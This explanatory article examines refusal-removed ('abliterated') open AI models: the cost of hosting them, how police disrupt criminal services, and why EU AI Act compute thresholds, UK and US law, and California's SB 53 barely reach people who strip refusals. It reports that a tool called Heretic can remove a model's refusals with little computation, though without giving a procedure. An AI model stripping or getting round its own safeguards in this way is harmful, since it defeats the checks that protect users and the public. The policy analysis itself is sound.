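Hardware limits who can run the largest models at home, but a hosted service can run an edited copy and charge for access, so the customer needs only a web browser. Abliteration leaves a model's size and speed unchanged, so the edited version costs about as much to run as the original. At Z.ai's price for GLM-5.3, a reply of 2,000 tokens costs less than one cent.

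Such a service also restores some of the control that is lost when people download a model. The operator can keep logs and close accounts, and the police can demand records or seize the servers, so customers who chose an uncensored model for privacy lose much of that privacy.

Police action against malware services gives some idea of how well this might work against openly criminal operators. Uren reports that an international operation took down 106 servers and domains belonging to one malware network in June 2026. Earlier targets of the same campaign often came back, one within about five months. Because of the disruption, criminals still lost time and money and trusted one another less. Nobody can disrupt a model on a private computer this way.

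### The EU AI Act and people who modify models

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and have a copyright policy, among other things. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find that figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3\times10^{22}$.

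Abliteration comes nowhere near this. Suppose Heretic makes 100 trial edits of Qwen3.8-27B and processes 200 prompts in each trial, at 200 tokens per prompt and reply together. That makes 4 million tokens. At 55.6 billion operations per token, the search takes

$$4\times10^{6}\times5.56\times10^{10}\approx2.2\times10^{17}$$

operations, about 150,000 times less than the threshold. Fine-tuning does not reach it either. Training needs roughly three times as many operations per token as inference, so 18,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about $1.5\times10^{18}$, still some 22,000 times too few.

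The Commission chose computing power because it roughly tracks how much a modification changes a model's general abilities. It is a bad measure for refusals, since most of them can be removed with very little computation. A hobbyist who uploads an abliterated model therefore does not take on a provider's duties. A company that builds a chatbot on the same model has other obligations under the Act, including making sure people know they are talking to an AI.

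### UK and US law

British and American law mostly deals with what people do with a model. Fraud and unauthorised access to computers are crimes whether or not an AI helped. The UK's Computer Misuse Act also makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A person who advertised an edited model to criminals might break that law, but it would be much harder to apply to someone who uploaded a general-purpose model without intending it for criminal use.

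Legislators have paid more attention to sexual images. Sharing them without consent is illegal in both the US and the UK, and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also covers creating them. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. At the time of Transformer's first investigation, neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them. The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, requires services that publish pornography to check their users' ages, but exempts text-only material.

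Laws aimed at advanced AI generally apply to the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the Heretic search above used. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as their abilities approached those of closed ones. Restrictions on new releases could limit what future uncensored models can do but would not affect the weights people already have.
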